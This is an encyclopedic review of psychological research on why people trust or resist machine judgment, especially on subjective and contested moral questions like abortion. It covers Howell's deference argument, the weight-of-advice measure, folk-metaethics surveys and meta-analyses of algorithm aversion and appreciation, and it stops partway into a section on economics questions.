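# Resistance to machine judgment on subjective and moral questions

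## Deference to machine judgment and how it is measured

Resistance to machine judgment is the tendency to trust a judgment less, or to object to a decision, because it comes from a machine rather than a person. In experiments since 2018, psychologists have linked it especially to moral decisions and to tasks that people regard as matters of taste or feeling. They usually call the machine an "algorithm", which can mean anything from a short statistical formula to a chatbot.

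In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, the philosopher Howell (2012) imagined a phone app that answers any moral question, such as whether the taste of a steak outweighs the animal's suffering. Howell thought relying on the app would be a poor way to form moral beliefs, even if moral questions have objective answers and some people know them. Anyone with a chatbot can now do roughly what Howell imagined. Whether people will do it matters most for contested value questions, on which informed people disagree because their values differ, not only their beliefs about the facts. Examples include abortion and the ethics of eating meat.

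### What counts as deference

Deference means adopting a source's judgment in place of one's own because the source gave it. Howell emphasizes what sustains a belief. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she may break a promise to a friend to visit a sick aunt. The chatbot says yes and adds that the friend would surely release her from the promise. If she sees the point and would keep her new view even after learning that the chatbot was faulty, an argument has persuaded her. If she would give up the view on learning this, she was deferring. The two cases look the same from outside, so deference remains hard to measure when systems give reasons with their answers.

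Howell also separates deferring in belief from deferring in action. A man who always wears the shirt his wife recommends may have no opinion about which shirt looks best. Some apparent moral deference concerns only facts, as when a person changes her mind about eating meat because a better-informed source tells her how much certain animals can suffer. Howell finds little to worry about in such cases. He is more troubled by a person who takes over a new value that does not follow from any she already held.

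Using a tool is different from deferring to it, because someone who hands a long division to a calculator still decides what to divide and what to do with the result. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of generative AI and mathematics learning, distinguishes calculators, which take over a narrow, well-defined subtask, from generative AI, to which users can give up control of the problem-solving itself. The second pattern is called "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave's term in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) for adopting AI outputs with minimal scrutiny. This is a strong and careless form of deference, but deference need not be careless, since a patient who accepts a good doctor's diagnosis also defers.

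*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out two views of how completely a source's judgment should replace one's own. On the first, which philosophers call preemptionism, the output of a reliable AI system should replace the user's own reasons altogether. The argument is that if a source is right more often than you are, mixing your own reasoning back in will on average make you less accurate. Lange rejects this view for AI, partly because users cannot see which considerations the system has missed, and prefers to treat the output as one weighty reason among others. For measurement, this means that deference can come in degrees, since a person may move all the way to the machine's answer or only a quarter of the way.

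A person may also repeat what others say without believing it. The classic evidence comes from *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956). Asch tested 123 male college students, each in a group whose other members were secretly working with the experimenter. Each person said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer, off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches, and the student heard all but one of them before his own turn. The students answered wrongly on 36.8 percent of those rounds, while people who judged the lines alone did so less than 1 percent of the time. Still, most of the students' answers were correct, and 24 percent of the students never erred.

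In psychology, conformity means changing an answer towards one that others have given. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes two causes. Informational influence leads a person to accept what others say as evidence about reality. Normative influence leads a person to meet others' expectations, sometimes by saying things she doesn't believe. To separate the two, the experimenters ran the line task both face to face and with partitions, where students answered by pressing buttons and saw lights that supposedly showed the others' answers. Over 24 misleading rounds, students made an average of 7.08 errors face to face and 5.92 behind the partitions. When the experimenters offered theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, the average behind the partitions rose to 12.47, and about half of those students mentioned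 a sense of obligation to the others.

Only informational influence produces deference in the sense used here. Normative influence produces public compliance, which may disappear once the person leaves the room. A machine that gives advice on a screen has no face to show disapproval, so compliance might play a smaller part with machines than with Asch's majorities. Researchers have since been able to test this by putting AI systems in the majority's place.

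### Ratings, choices and changed answers

The easiest way to study deference to machine judgment is to ask people about it. Participants read about a machine, or see it at work, and rate how much they trust it or how confident they are in it, often on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. For moral decisions, they usually give a permissibility rating, which scores how acceptable it is for a given person or machine to make the decision. These ratings measure attitudes well enough but are weaker evidence of behaviour. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) cites work by Himmelstein and Budescu in which people's stated preference for human or algorithmic advice did not predict whether they used it. The paper also criticises some experimenters for describing the human's expertise but leaving the algorithm's vague, which biases answers towards the human.

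A second method is to have people choose between a human's judgment and a machine's, sometimes with a bonus that depends on the accuracy of their choice, and count how many pick each. The result depends heavily on whose judgment the machine's is compared with. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to choose the estimate that would determine their bonus in a task about airline traffic. 88 percent chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, while 66 percent chose it over their own. A researcher who ran only the second comparison might attribute people's choices to dislike of machines when they partly reflect a preference for one's own opinion.

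In a choice of this kind the machine is a decider: its output settles the matter. A machine can also be an advisor, whose output a person may accept or reject, and for advisors researchers have a finer instrument. The participant answers a question, sees the advice, and answers again. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant then travels:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

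On a scale from 1 ("not wrong at all") to 9 ("extremely wrong"), a participant might first rate an act at 7, see the machine's rating of 3, and give a final answer of 6. Her weight of advice is (6 − 7) / (3 − 7) = 0.25, meaning that she moved a quarter of the way to the machine's rating. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 that she adopted it. When a participant moves away from the advice or overshoots it, Logg and colleagues follow the common practice of counting the result as 0 or 1, respectively. The typical weight for human advisors is 0.30 to 0.35, well below the 0.5 that would usually make people most accurate when the advisor is one randomly chosen person.

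The weight of advice has three limitations. It is undefined when the participant's first answer equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero. It also does not reflect where on the scale an answer moves. The participant in the example still rates the act on the "wrong" side of the midpoint, so her verdict has softened but not reversed. Finally, the measure cannot by itself separate deference from persuasion. When the advice is only a number, it contains no argument, so a change of answer must come from the participant's view of the source or from second thoughts. If a chatbot also gives reasons, the measure combines their effect with that of the source.

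The simplest way to avoid that problem is to hold the advice fixed and vary only the label. Logg and colleagues showed 202 people a photograph of a man and asked them to guess his weight. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off his actual weight. Half read that the advice came from other people, and half read that it came from an algorithm. Both labels were accurate because the algorithm averaged people's guesses. The average weight of advice was 0.30 with the human label and 0.45 with the algorithm label.

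To compare results across different scales, researchers report Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. In the photograph experiment, the averages differed by 0.15 and the standard deviations were 0.35 and 0.37, or about 0.36 combined, so d was 0.15 divided by 0.36, or 0.42. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The two groups still overlap heavily at a d of 0.42. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the algorithm group would give the advice more weight than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 62 times in 100.

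### Aversion and appreciation

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies and reported that statistical formulas predicted human behaviour better than experts did, but the experts were unconvinced. For decades researchers repeated anecdotes like this but had little evidence about when or why people reject algorithms.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of whether people choose a statistical model's forecasts over human ones. In the first, 361 people acted as business-school admissions officers and forecast how well real past students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Some participants first went through 15 practice cases and saw how the model had performed, how they themselves had performed, or both; others saw neither. Each then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus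 over ten further cases. The model was the better choice in every condition of every study, yet people who had seen it perform, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it. They also had less confidence in it. On a five-point scale, confidence averaged 2.49 among those who had seen only the model perform and 2.63 among those who had seen both the model and themselves, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts. Seeing a human make larger mistakes did not lower confidence in the human to a comparable degree. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both perform, and 83 percent of them saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to choose it.

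Dietvorst and colleagues named this algorithm aversion. The term has since broadened to cover any preference for human judgment over a machine's when the machine's is at least as good, or when the experimenter describes both in the same way.

Four years later Logg and colleagues reported the opposite preference, which they called algorithm appreciation. People gave the same judgment more weight when they thought a machine had produced it. The effect extended beyond the photograph task. When people forecast the chart positions of pop songs, they gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.37 and other people's advice a weight of 0.21. When they predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable a stranger would find a potential date, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the dating experiment, and on average they expected people to favour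 the human advice. But 70 national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, which made their forecasts less accurate.

The two findings are mostly compatible as results of particular experiments, though they contradict each other as general claims about whether people trust machines. Logg and colleagues never showed participants the algorithm's past errors, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were about evenly split. The teams also relied on different measures. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) had participants choose the decider, while Logg and colleagues (2019) mainly measured how much weight participants gave to an advisor. A meta-analysis of 163 studies, described in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), attributes much of the wider disagreement to what people think of the machine's ability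 and of the task. Neither team asked participants what is right or wrong, and even the dating experiment, the most subjective one, had them predict someone else's taste.

### The argument from resistance

The later experiments on subjective and moral tasks suggest an argument that people will not hand contested value questions over to machines. It has four premises:

1. People see contested value questions as subjective or moral.
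2. On questions that they see in that way, people give a machine's judgment less weight than a human's.
3. This holds when the machine only advises, as well as when it decides.
4. The resistance will last, and nobody can easily remove it or find a way round it.

Therefore, the argument concludes, contested value questions are protected from deference to machines.

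## What makes a task subjective, emotional or moral

Under the argument's first premise, people may see a contested value question as subjective, moral, or both. The question of which of two songs is better is subjective but not moral, while many people think it is simply true that robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is wrong. An experiment on song recommendations is therefore relevant to moral questions only if people think about both kinds of question in similar ways.

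### Subjective and emotional tasks

In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) call a task objective if it involves quantifiable and measurable facts, and subjective if it is open to interpretation and depends more on personal opinion or intuition. Later researchers have built on this definition, which comes from consumer research. Perceived task objectivity is the degree to which people see a task as a matter of measurable fact rather than opinion, taste or intuition.

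The definition covers both whether an answer can be checked and how people reach it, and a task can be subjective in one respect but not the other. In the Remote Associates Test, people see three words and look for a fourth that goes with all of them, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". People often find the solution by free association, but anyone can check it. *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task* describes an experiment with this test in which participants consistently favoured the algorithmic advice, although the researchers had expected some aversion to algorithms.

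People's ratings of how objective a task is do not closely follow whether it has a checkable answer. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) lists 27 tasks from most to least objective, nearly all of them taken from an experiment by Castelo and colleagues. Estimating air traffic comes first and diagnosing a disease third. Predicting whether an offender will commit another crime comes 21st, two places below playing the piano, and predicting how funny a joke is comes 23rd. Both predictions can be checked, by seeing whether the offender commits another crime and by counting how many people laugh at the joke.

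An emotional task is one that people think takes feeling, empathy or emotional understanding to do well. Castelo and colleagues report that people associate objective tasks with "cognitive" abilities and subjective tasks with "emotional" ones, but the two don't always go together. Telling from a friend's face whether she is upset takes emotional understanding, even though the question has an objective answer. Choosing a font is subjective but takes little empathy. A task can also arouse emotion without requiring any. A cancer diagnosis may terrify the patient, but the pathologist needs only training and a microscope to make it.

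### Difficulty, stakes, tailoring and checkable answers

Being unsure of the answer to a difficult question is different from thinking that it has no correct answer. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, point out that someone may not know whether Mars is bigger than Venus and still be certain that the question has a correct answer. In matters of taste, by contrast, a person may know at once that she prefers one singer to another without thinking that anyone who disagrees is mistaken.

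High stakes can be confused with subjectivity because people also hesitate to give machines consequential tasks. Michel and Siegrist (2026), in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, measured the two separately in a survey of 923 adults in German-speaking Switzerland. Participants rated 17 tasks from 0 to 100 on how objective the task is, how much risk an error would carry, and how far an AI should do it instead of a human.

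Participants gave forecasting the weather and delivering a court judgment the same average objectivity score, 63. But they preferred an AI involvement of 62 for the forecast and 22 for the judgment, the lowest of any task. They rated the risk of error at 41 for the forecast and 71 for the judgment. Composing a song scored only 33 for objectivity, but participants considered it the least risky task and preferred an AI involvement of 33. So they wanted more AI in a subjective task with low stakes than in a fairly objective one with high stakes. A court judgment is also a moral matter, so risk may not explain the whole gap.

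Across the 17 tasks, the more objective ones also tended to seem riskier, with a correlation of 0.57. People accepted AI more for objective tasks and less for risky ones, so a comparison that ignores risk may understate the role of objectivity. Seventeen tasks are few for such an analysis, but stakes and objectivity are clearly different. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* treats matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather as tasks where failure seldom does serious harm, though only forecasting involves much measurement.

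A task needs tailoring when the right answer depends on the person it concerns. The right dose of a drug may depend on a patient's weight without being a matter of opinion. In the Swiss survey, medical diagnosis had the second-highest objectivity score, 65, behind only the grading of a mathematics exam. Michel and Siegrist suggest that people may still want less AI in medicine partly because they fear it will overlook what is particular to them, a worry researchers call uniqueness neglect. A question of taste, on the other hand, may need no tailoring. In one of Goodwin and Darley's experiments, 84 percent of students called it an opinion that Shakespeare was a better writer than Dan Brown, who wrote *The Da Vinci Code*.

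The last property is the lack of a checkable answer. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, distinguishes tasks with a "ground truth", such as predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan, from subjective tasks, where there is little agreement on the correct output, such as judging whether a remark is toxic. But some factual questions also have answers that nobody can check because the evidence is gone, such as what Julius Caesar ate on the morning of his death.

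Researchers can also make a matter of taste checkable by changing the question. People don't agree on which film is best, but researchers can check which one earns the most. Many experiments on "subjective" tasks do this by asking how funny other people will find a joke, or how much a stranger will like a date. The answers are facts about people's tastes, which a machine might predict without having any taste of its own. Such facts don't settle whether eating meat is wrong, unless the answer depends on what people believe about it.

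### How objective people think morality is

A moral task is one whose answer is a moral judgment or depends on one. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, told their participants that to make a moral judgment is to evaluate something, for example as morally wrong or as virtuous. This definition leaves open whether such judgments can be true. Philosophers study that question in metaethics, and researchers call ordinary people's views about it folk metaethics.

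Goodwin and Darley asked 50 Princeton undergraduates to rate their agreement with 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and tastes, and to label each one true, false or an opinion. Each student then read that another person sharply disagreed with them about five of the statements, and said whether that person was surely mistaken or whether it was possible that neither was mistaken. The researchers used these answers to score how objective the student considered each of the five statements, from 1 to 3. Students who called a statement true and the other person mistaken scored 3, those who called it an opinion and thought neither need be mistaken scored 1, and those who gave mixed answers scored 2. Facts averaged 2.91, ethical statements 2.56, conventions 2.00 and tastes 1.34.

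A second experiment, with 76 people, replaced the labels with a clearer question: can there be a correct answer as to whether this statement is true? Ethical statements now averaged 2.60, factual statements 2.70 and statements of taste 1.43. The difference between ethical and factual statements was small enough to be due to chance. On this evidence, most people do not see moral claims as subjective.

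However, these averages mostly concern uncontroversial moral questions. For the stage about disagreement, the experimenters picked statements on which the participant had a strong view. In the second experiment, 97 percent of participants considered a statement about cheating on a lifeguard exam, and 89 percent considered one about robbing a bank. No participant in either experiment considered a statement about abortion at that stage.

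In the earlier stage, which covered all 26 statements, students treated contested moral questions more like matters of taste, such as the merits of singers and films, than like the wrongness of the bank robbery. In the first experiment, 39 percent called the wrongness of the robbery an opinion, but 92 percent said so of the claim that early abortion is permissible. The average for statements of taste was 91 percent. In the second experiment, 83 percent thought there could be a correct answer about the robbery, but only 22 percent thought so about abortion and 17 percent about helping a terminally ill friend to die. The average for statements of taste was also 17 percent.

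Only 13 of the 50 people in the first experiment and 9 of the 76 in the second gave all eight ethical statements the same status. People tended to treat a moral claim as more objective the more strongly they agreed with it, but agreement alone did not make a claim seem objective. Nearly everyone thought giving anonymously to charity was good, but only 51 percent thought there could be a correct answer about it. In a third experiment, with 247 Princeton students, those who based their ethics on God were more objectivist about abortion. Political attitudes did not predict objectivism about any of the three cases tested.

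Philosophers have disputed what this method measures. Beebe argues that many tools for studying folk metaethics have conceptual problems, and Pölzler and Wright list ten worries about earlier studies. One is that the studies left out answers that ordinary people might favour. Someone who thinks each culture determines what is right for its members can consistently say that a dissenter from her own culture is mistaken. Goodwin and Darley's method could misclassify her as believing in objective moral truth. Participants' views on abortion itself may also have influenced their answers about what kind of question it is.

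To avoid such problems, Pölzler and Wright first taught people the difference between making a moral judgment and making a claim about the nature of morality, and tested whether they had understood. They surveyed 172 people and kept 117, all students at an American college or workers from an online platform. The survey took 45 minutes on average. Pölzler and Wright asked each participant about morality in general and then about up to ten specific statements that the participant had classified as moral. When someone said that one party to a disagreement must be wrong, they asked that person to imagine the two parties in different cultures and then, if necessary, under different divine commands.

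These results reversed the earlier findings. About 77 percent of the answers on morality in general, and 88 percent of those on specific statements, implied that there are no objective moral truths. In 59 percent of the answers on abortion, moral truth depended on the individual, in 24 percent it depended on the culture, and in 15 percent it was objective or set by God. Abortion no longer stood out, because the share of answers denying objective truth was 86 percent, close to the average for all ten statements.

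The design may have pushed people toward denying objective truth. Most tasks offered four answers that denied it and only two that affirmed it, so a person who picked at random would have denied it two times in three. The material was also hard, and only 35 percent of the students sorted every example sentence correctly at the first attempt. But Pölzler and Wright report that their disagreement questions gave sensible results in a separate study, where people mostly treated science as objective and personal preferences as not objective.

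The two studies disagree far more about racial discrimination than about abortion. In Goodwin and Darley's second experiment, 79 percent of participants thought there could be a correct answer as to whether discrimination is wrong, while 98 percent of the answers about it in Pölzler and Wright's survey denied objective truth. In both studies, most participants did not treat abortion as a question with an objectively correct answer. That supports the first premise of the argument for at least one contested value question, though the samples were small, American and included many students. The evidence on morality as a whole is less settled. After rereading four early studies, Pölzler concludes that most people think there are objective truths about some moral issues and not about others. Sarkissian, in *Aspects of Folk Morality*, calls folk views of morality "woolier" than most philosophers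 have assumed.

People can deny that morality is objective without thinking it is a matter of personal opinion. When Pölzler and Wright asked about morality in general, the most popular view, with 36 percent of answers, was that cultures determine what is right. On this view, an individual can be wrong about morality, and a good survey could measure much of what is right. Someone who holds it rejects objective moral truth in the philosophers' sense, but might still see a moral task as fairly objective by Castelo and colleagues' definition.

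### Six hard cases

| Task | Seen as subjective | Needs feeling | Moral | High stakes | Needs tailoring | Checkable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending a joke | yes | partly | no | no | yes | yes |
| Choosing a date | yes | yes | no | seldom | yes | partly |
| Granting parole | mixed | disputed | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Ranking patients for a kidney | unknown | disputed | yes | yes | partly | partly |
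| Splitting money with a charity | mixed | disputed | yes | seldom | partly | no |
| Saying whether abortion is wrong | mostly | disputed | yes | yes | no | no |

The usual examples of subjective tasks are recommending jokes and dates. These have little in common with judging abortion, except that people see all three as matters of opinion. A listener knows within seconds if a recommended joke isn't funny, but nothing comparable happens to show a person that a chatbot's verdict on abortion was mistaken.

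Parole decisions combine a forecast with a value judgment. Whether a prisoner will reoffend is a factual question, although the authorities learn the answer only for prisoners they release. How much risk the public should bear for the sake of a prisoner's freedom is a value judgment that no record of past cases can settle. In kidney allocation, doctors can estimate how many years each patient would gain from a transplant, but whether those years should count for more than the time a sicker patient has already waited is also a value judgment. A fair ranking can be tailored to patients only to a limited extent, because it considers each patient's condition but applies the same rule to everyone. People may see either task as more or less objective depending on whether they are thinking of the forecast or the value judgment.

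Deciding how to split 50 dollars with a charity is a moral choice without high stakes or difficult calculations. This makes it useful to experimenters, because if people reject a machine's advice about it, fear of a disastrous error is unlikely to be the reason.

### Different reasons to resist

Suppose a woman and her brother both reject a chatbot's advice on abortion. She thinks the question has a correct answer, but that finding it takes a conscience, which the machine lacks. She might accept the same advice from a priest. Her brother thinks abortion is a matter of opinion and nobody is in a position to correct him, so he would ignore the priest too. An experimenter who offered them only the chatbot's advice would record the same resistance from both, but only the woman shows algorithm aversion, because she objects to the machine in particular.

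People with either belief might still accept a machine's moral judgment. Someone who thinks moral questions have correct answers has a reason to consult whoever is likely to know them, and she may come to think a machine does. Goodwin and Darley mention a philosophical argument that people like her should be more open to opposing views because they have something to learn. Goodwin and Darley suspect that such people instead listen less because they are sure they already have the truth, but did not test this. Someone who thinks her culture settles moral questions might trust a chatbot to tell her what her culture believes.

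People who see a question as a matter of opinion may not care where an answer comes from. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked participants to evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions, and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. The participants did not systematically favour the human answers.

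## Trust in algorithms on subjective tasks

The argument's second premise is that people give a machine's judgment less weight than a human's on questions they see as subjective or moral. Most of the evidence on subjective questions comes from consumer research on choices like films, dates and investments, so it bears only indirectly on contested value questions. But in the surveys of folk metaethics, most participants denied that the question of abortion has an objectively correct answer. If people distrust machines on matters of opinion in general, we would expect them to distrust machines on abortion too.

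### Trust ratings and advertisements

Castelo and colleagues ran six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. In the first, they measured trust across 26 tasks, including investing in stocks, driving a subway train, hiring employees and playing the piano. Some participants rated how much they would trust a qualified human with each task, and others rated how much they would trust an algorithm. Bo and colleagues, who later adapted the experiment for language models, report that the original participants trusted the algorithm less on 20 of the 26 tasks (77 percent). The exceptions included predicting the stock market, forecasting the weather, analysing data and giving directions.

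Trust in algorithms rose with the perceived objectivity of the task. But people preferred humans for nearly all of the 26 tasks, so subjectivity cannot explain the whole preference unless nearly all of them count as subjective. The exceptions were also tasks that people already left to computers. Michel and Siegrist point out that nobody can normally forecast the weather or analyse data without a computer. Castelo and colleagues themselves found that people rely on algorithms more for tasks where they have already used them, so part of the apparent effect of objectivity may come from familiarity.

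To measure behaviour, Castelo and colleagues ran four Facebook advertisements offering either dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. The human dating adviser drew clicks from 2.1 percent of viewers and the algorithm from 0.5 percent. For financial advice, the figures were 1.8 and 1.6 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

A fourfold difference is large, and people scrolling through Facebook are not trying to please an experimenter. Still, the comparison involves only one subjective topic and one objective topic, and dating differs from investing in other ways, such as being more intimate. Even the most successful advertisement drew a click from only about one viewer in fifty, so the result concerns a small and perhaps unusual minority. Facebook also chooses which users see an advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond, so the four audiences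 may have differed. Finally, a click shows interest in a service, but the viewer has not yet received any advice or decided whether to follow it.

Castelo and colleagues attribute the pattern to doubts about machines' competence. People credit algorithms with logic but not with emotion or intuition, and so expect algorithms to do badly at tasks that seem to need these. Evidence that an algorithm outperforms humans is also less convincing when the task seems subjective. The researchers raised trust by describing the task as more quantifiable or the algorithm as more humanlike.

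*Making Sense of Recommendations* (Yeomans and colleagues, 2019) found that people rated humans as better than an algorithm at predicting how funny a joke is. *Artificial Intelligence in Utilitarian vs. Hedonic Contexts* (Longoni and Cian, 2022) found that people preferred an AI's recommendations when they cared about a product's practical qualities, and a human's when they cared about the pleasure it would give.

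Yet there was contrary evidence from the start. In the experiments on pop songs and potential dates, Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to other people's. Researchers at Radboud University later gave more than 1,000 people scenarios about online dating and buying shares, nearly the same topics as in the advertisements. AIhub (2023) reported that participants did not mind accepting an algorithm's decisions as long as they were reasonably sure of getting something they wanted.

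### Two decades of experiments combined

Individual experiments had conflicting findings, so researchers turned to meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. The largest on consumers is *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025). It covers 440 effects from 172 studies published between 2002 and 2023, with 76,142 participants in total. Each effect compares responses to a machine with responses to a human, and one study can supply several. A negative Cohen's d means that people responded less favourably to the machine.

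The average effect was small, at −0.21, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.29 to −0.14. The bell-curve calculation used for the photograph experiment implies that a person responding to a human would give a more favourable response than a person responding to a machine about 56 times in 100.

Individual results ranged from −2.43 to 1.66, and little of this variation came from chance. Zehnle and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new, similar experiment would probably fall between −1.20 and 0.78, a range that runs from severe aversion to strong appreciation. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular task, and it is more useful to ask which features of an experiment go with stronger aversion.

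Zehnle and colleagues found little evidence that aversion to algorithms depends on whether a task is objective or subjective. The 350 effects from objective tasks averaged −0.19, and the 69 from subjective tasks averaged −0.26. If objectivity made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 37 times in 100. The gap of 0.07 has a standard error of 0.08, so the data are compatible with up to about 0.23 of extra aversion on subjective tasks, and also with slightly less aversion than on objective ones. With only 69 subjective effects, the analysis could not rule out a modest difference, but the pooled data show nothing like the fourfold gap in clicks on the dating advertisements.

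Other features of the experiments mattered more:

| Feature | Weaker aversion (number of effects) | Stronger aversion (number of effects) | p-value of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | objective: −0.19 (350) | subjective: −0.26 (69) | 0.37 |
| Stakes | low: −0.17 (278) | high: −0.28 (162) | 0.11 |
| Machine's autonomy | limited: −0.05 (86) | extensive: −0.28 (351) | below 0.001 |
| Human alternative | non-expert: 0.01 (83) | expert: −0.27 (355) | 0.012 |
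| Each participant responds to | one source: −0.19 (393) | both sources: −0.38 (47) | 0.04 |

The autonomy result bears on the argument's third premise, that people resist a machine's advice as well as its decisions, because a machine with limited autonomy resembles an advisor and one with extensive autonomy resembles a decider. When the machine had limited autonomy, the average effect was so close to zero that Zehnle and colleagues could not distinguish it from no aversion. This average covers tasks of every kind, so it does not settle how people respond to a machine that advises on a moral question. It does mean that evidence about machines with the final say, which supplied four-fifths of the effects, is a poor basis for predicting how people respond to advisors.

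The result also depended on the human comparator, since people preferred experts to machines but on average did not prefer ordinary people to machines. An expert on a medical question is easy to name, but on whether abortion is wrong, one person might name a priest, another might name a philosopher, and a third would deny that anyone is an expert. For many people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot's opinion on such a question is a friend's opinion, or none. Aversion was also twice as strong when participants responded to both a human and a machine (last row of the table), whereas someone who consults a chatbot at home usually sees only the chatbot's answer.

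Aversion also varied with what researchers measured. It averaged −0.31 for feelings, −0.22 for behaviour and −0.11 for cognitive responses, such as judgments of how competent the machine is. People therefore disliked the machines more than they doubted them, which does not fit well with the explanation of Castelo and colleagues, which treats doubts about competence as the main cause. However, the pooled figures cover both objective and subjective tasks.

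### Differences between domains

The average in entertainment and lifestyle was −0.18, a slightly weaker aversion than in the whole collection. If subjectivity drove aversion, it should be strong there, because these areas involve questions of taste. The average was −0.26 in investing and finance, where Castelo and colleagues had found no reliable aversion using advertisements. Aversion was weakest in operations and management, at −0.12.

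People were much more averse to machines in law and public safety (an average of −0.45) and in social welfare (−0.40). Both averages differ from the one for operations and management by more than chance would readily explain. Aversion was stronger only in transportation, at −0.80. All three averages come from few effects, with 28 for law and public safety, 15 for social welfare and only seven for transportation.

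Like parole decisions, decisions about prison sentences and public assistance involve a value judgment, carry high stakes, and often affect someone other than the person who chose the machine. The domain figures cannot separate the effects of these properties. They suggest, however, that if people are unusually resistant to machine judgment on contested value questions, the reason has more to do with what those questions share with court decisions than with what they share with choosing a song.

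### Capability and personalization

A second meta-analysis, Qin, Lu and colleagues' *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), is the one of 163 studies that MIT described. It proposes the Capability–Personalization Framework to explain when aversion turns into appreciation. According to the framework, people prefer a machine only when they think it is more capable than humans at a task and that the task doesn't need tailoring to the individual. Otherwise, they prefer the human.

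To test this, coders rated each decision context on both properties, and Qin and colleagues divided the contexts into four quadrants. The first column of effect sizes below comes from splitting the contexts at the median rating on each scale. The second excludes eight extreme results, and the third includes only studies that scored at or above the median for quality.

| Machine more capable? | Tailoring needed? | d, split at the median | d, without outliers | d, better studies |
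|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| yes | yes | −0.36 | −0.43 | −0.39 |
| no | yes | −0.40 | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| no | no | −0.70 | −0.47 | −0.67 |

Appreciation appears only in the first row, as the framework predicts, and it holds under each change in the analysis. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports, for example, that people prefer a machine for predicting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting. They are reluctant to rely on one to diagnose skin cancer or recommend films because they want someone to treat them as individuals, even though machines can match people at both tasks. Running an experiment with human participants needs little tailoring, but people do not think a machine can do it well.

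The effects also vary widely around these averages. In the top row, Qin and colleagues expect 80 percent of true effects to fall between −0.26 and 0.66, so some experiments would find aversion even there. In the bottom row, the range is −1.87 to 0.46.

The framework offers a different explanation for the dating advertisements. Dating advice and film recommendations are subjective, but good ones also depend on who is asking. When researchers compare these tasks with data analysis or weather forecasting, they change both the subjectivity and the need for tailoring, so either could cause the aversion.

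Qin and colleagues also tested properties closer to those in Castelo and colleagues' account. Thirteen coders, who agreed well with one another, rated 93 decision contexts from 1 to 6 on how much they involved logical reasoning and how much they involved emotions. Qin and colleagues then combined the reasoning ratings with the need for tailoring, the emotion ratings with the machine's capability, and the reasoning ratings with the emotion ratings. None of the three combinations significantly predicted when people would prefer the machine.

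If Castelo and colleagues are right about the abilities people associate with subjective tasks, people should distrust machines most in contexts that are emotional and not very analytical. Across 41 effects from contexts that the coders rated this way, with 3,601 participants, the average was 0.03, or practically no preference. The confidence interval is wide, from −0.34 to 0.40, so some aversion remains possible. Among highly analytical contexts, however, aversion was stronger in the more emotional ones (an average of −0.40) than in the less emotional ones (−0.17). This difference was barely statistically significant.

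When Qin and colleagues combined the emotional ratings with perceived capability, capability accounted for nearly all the difference in the averages. Where coders considered the machine more capable than humans, the averages were 0.07 for less emotional contexts and 0.18 for more emotional ones. Where they considered it less capable, the averages were −0.53 and −0.50.

That last result is compatible with Castelo and colleagues' view that subjectivity reduces trust by making machines seem less capable. If they are right, comparing only tasks on which machines seem equally capable would hide the effect of subjectivity, just as comparing only smokers and non-smokers with equally damaged lungs would hide much of the harm of smoking. But this would not explain why emotional and unanalytical contexts still produced no clear aversion in the test that left capability out.

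The framework poses a problem for the argument from resistance when it is applied to contested value questions. An answer to whether abortion is wrong in general does not need to be tailored to the person asking, whereas a good answer for a woman deciding whether to have one depends on her circumstances. On the general question, the framework therefore leaves only perceived capability as an obstacle. If people came to believe that a machine reasons about ethics better than humans do, the framework implies that they would prefer its judgment. This application goes well beyond most of the framework's evidence. Qin and colleagues' collection includes a few experiments on moral decisions, such as those by Bigman and Gray (2018), but far more on hiring, medicine, news and money.

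### Objective and subjective questions in economics

A basic weakness of comparing meta-analytic averages is that the subjective and objective tasks come from different experiments, with different machines and participants. Antoniou instead varied the type of question within a single experiment. Her theory also gives a reason why subjectivity might matter.

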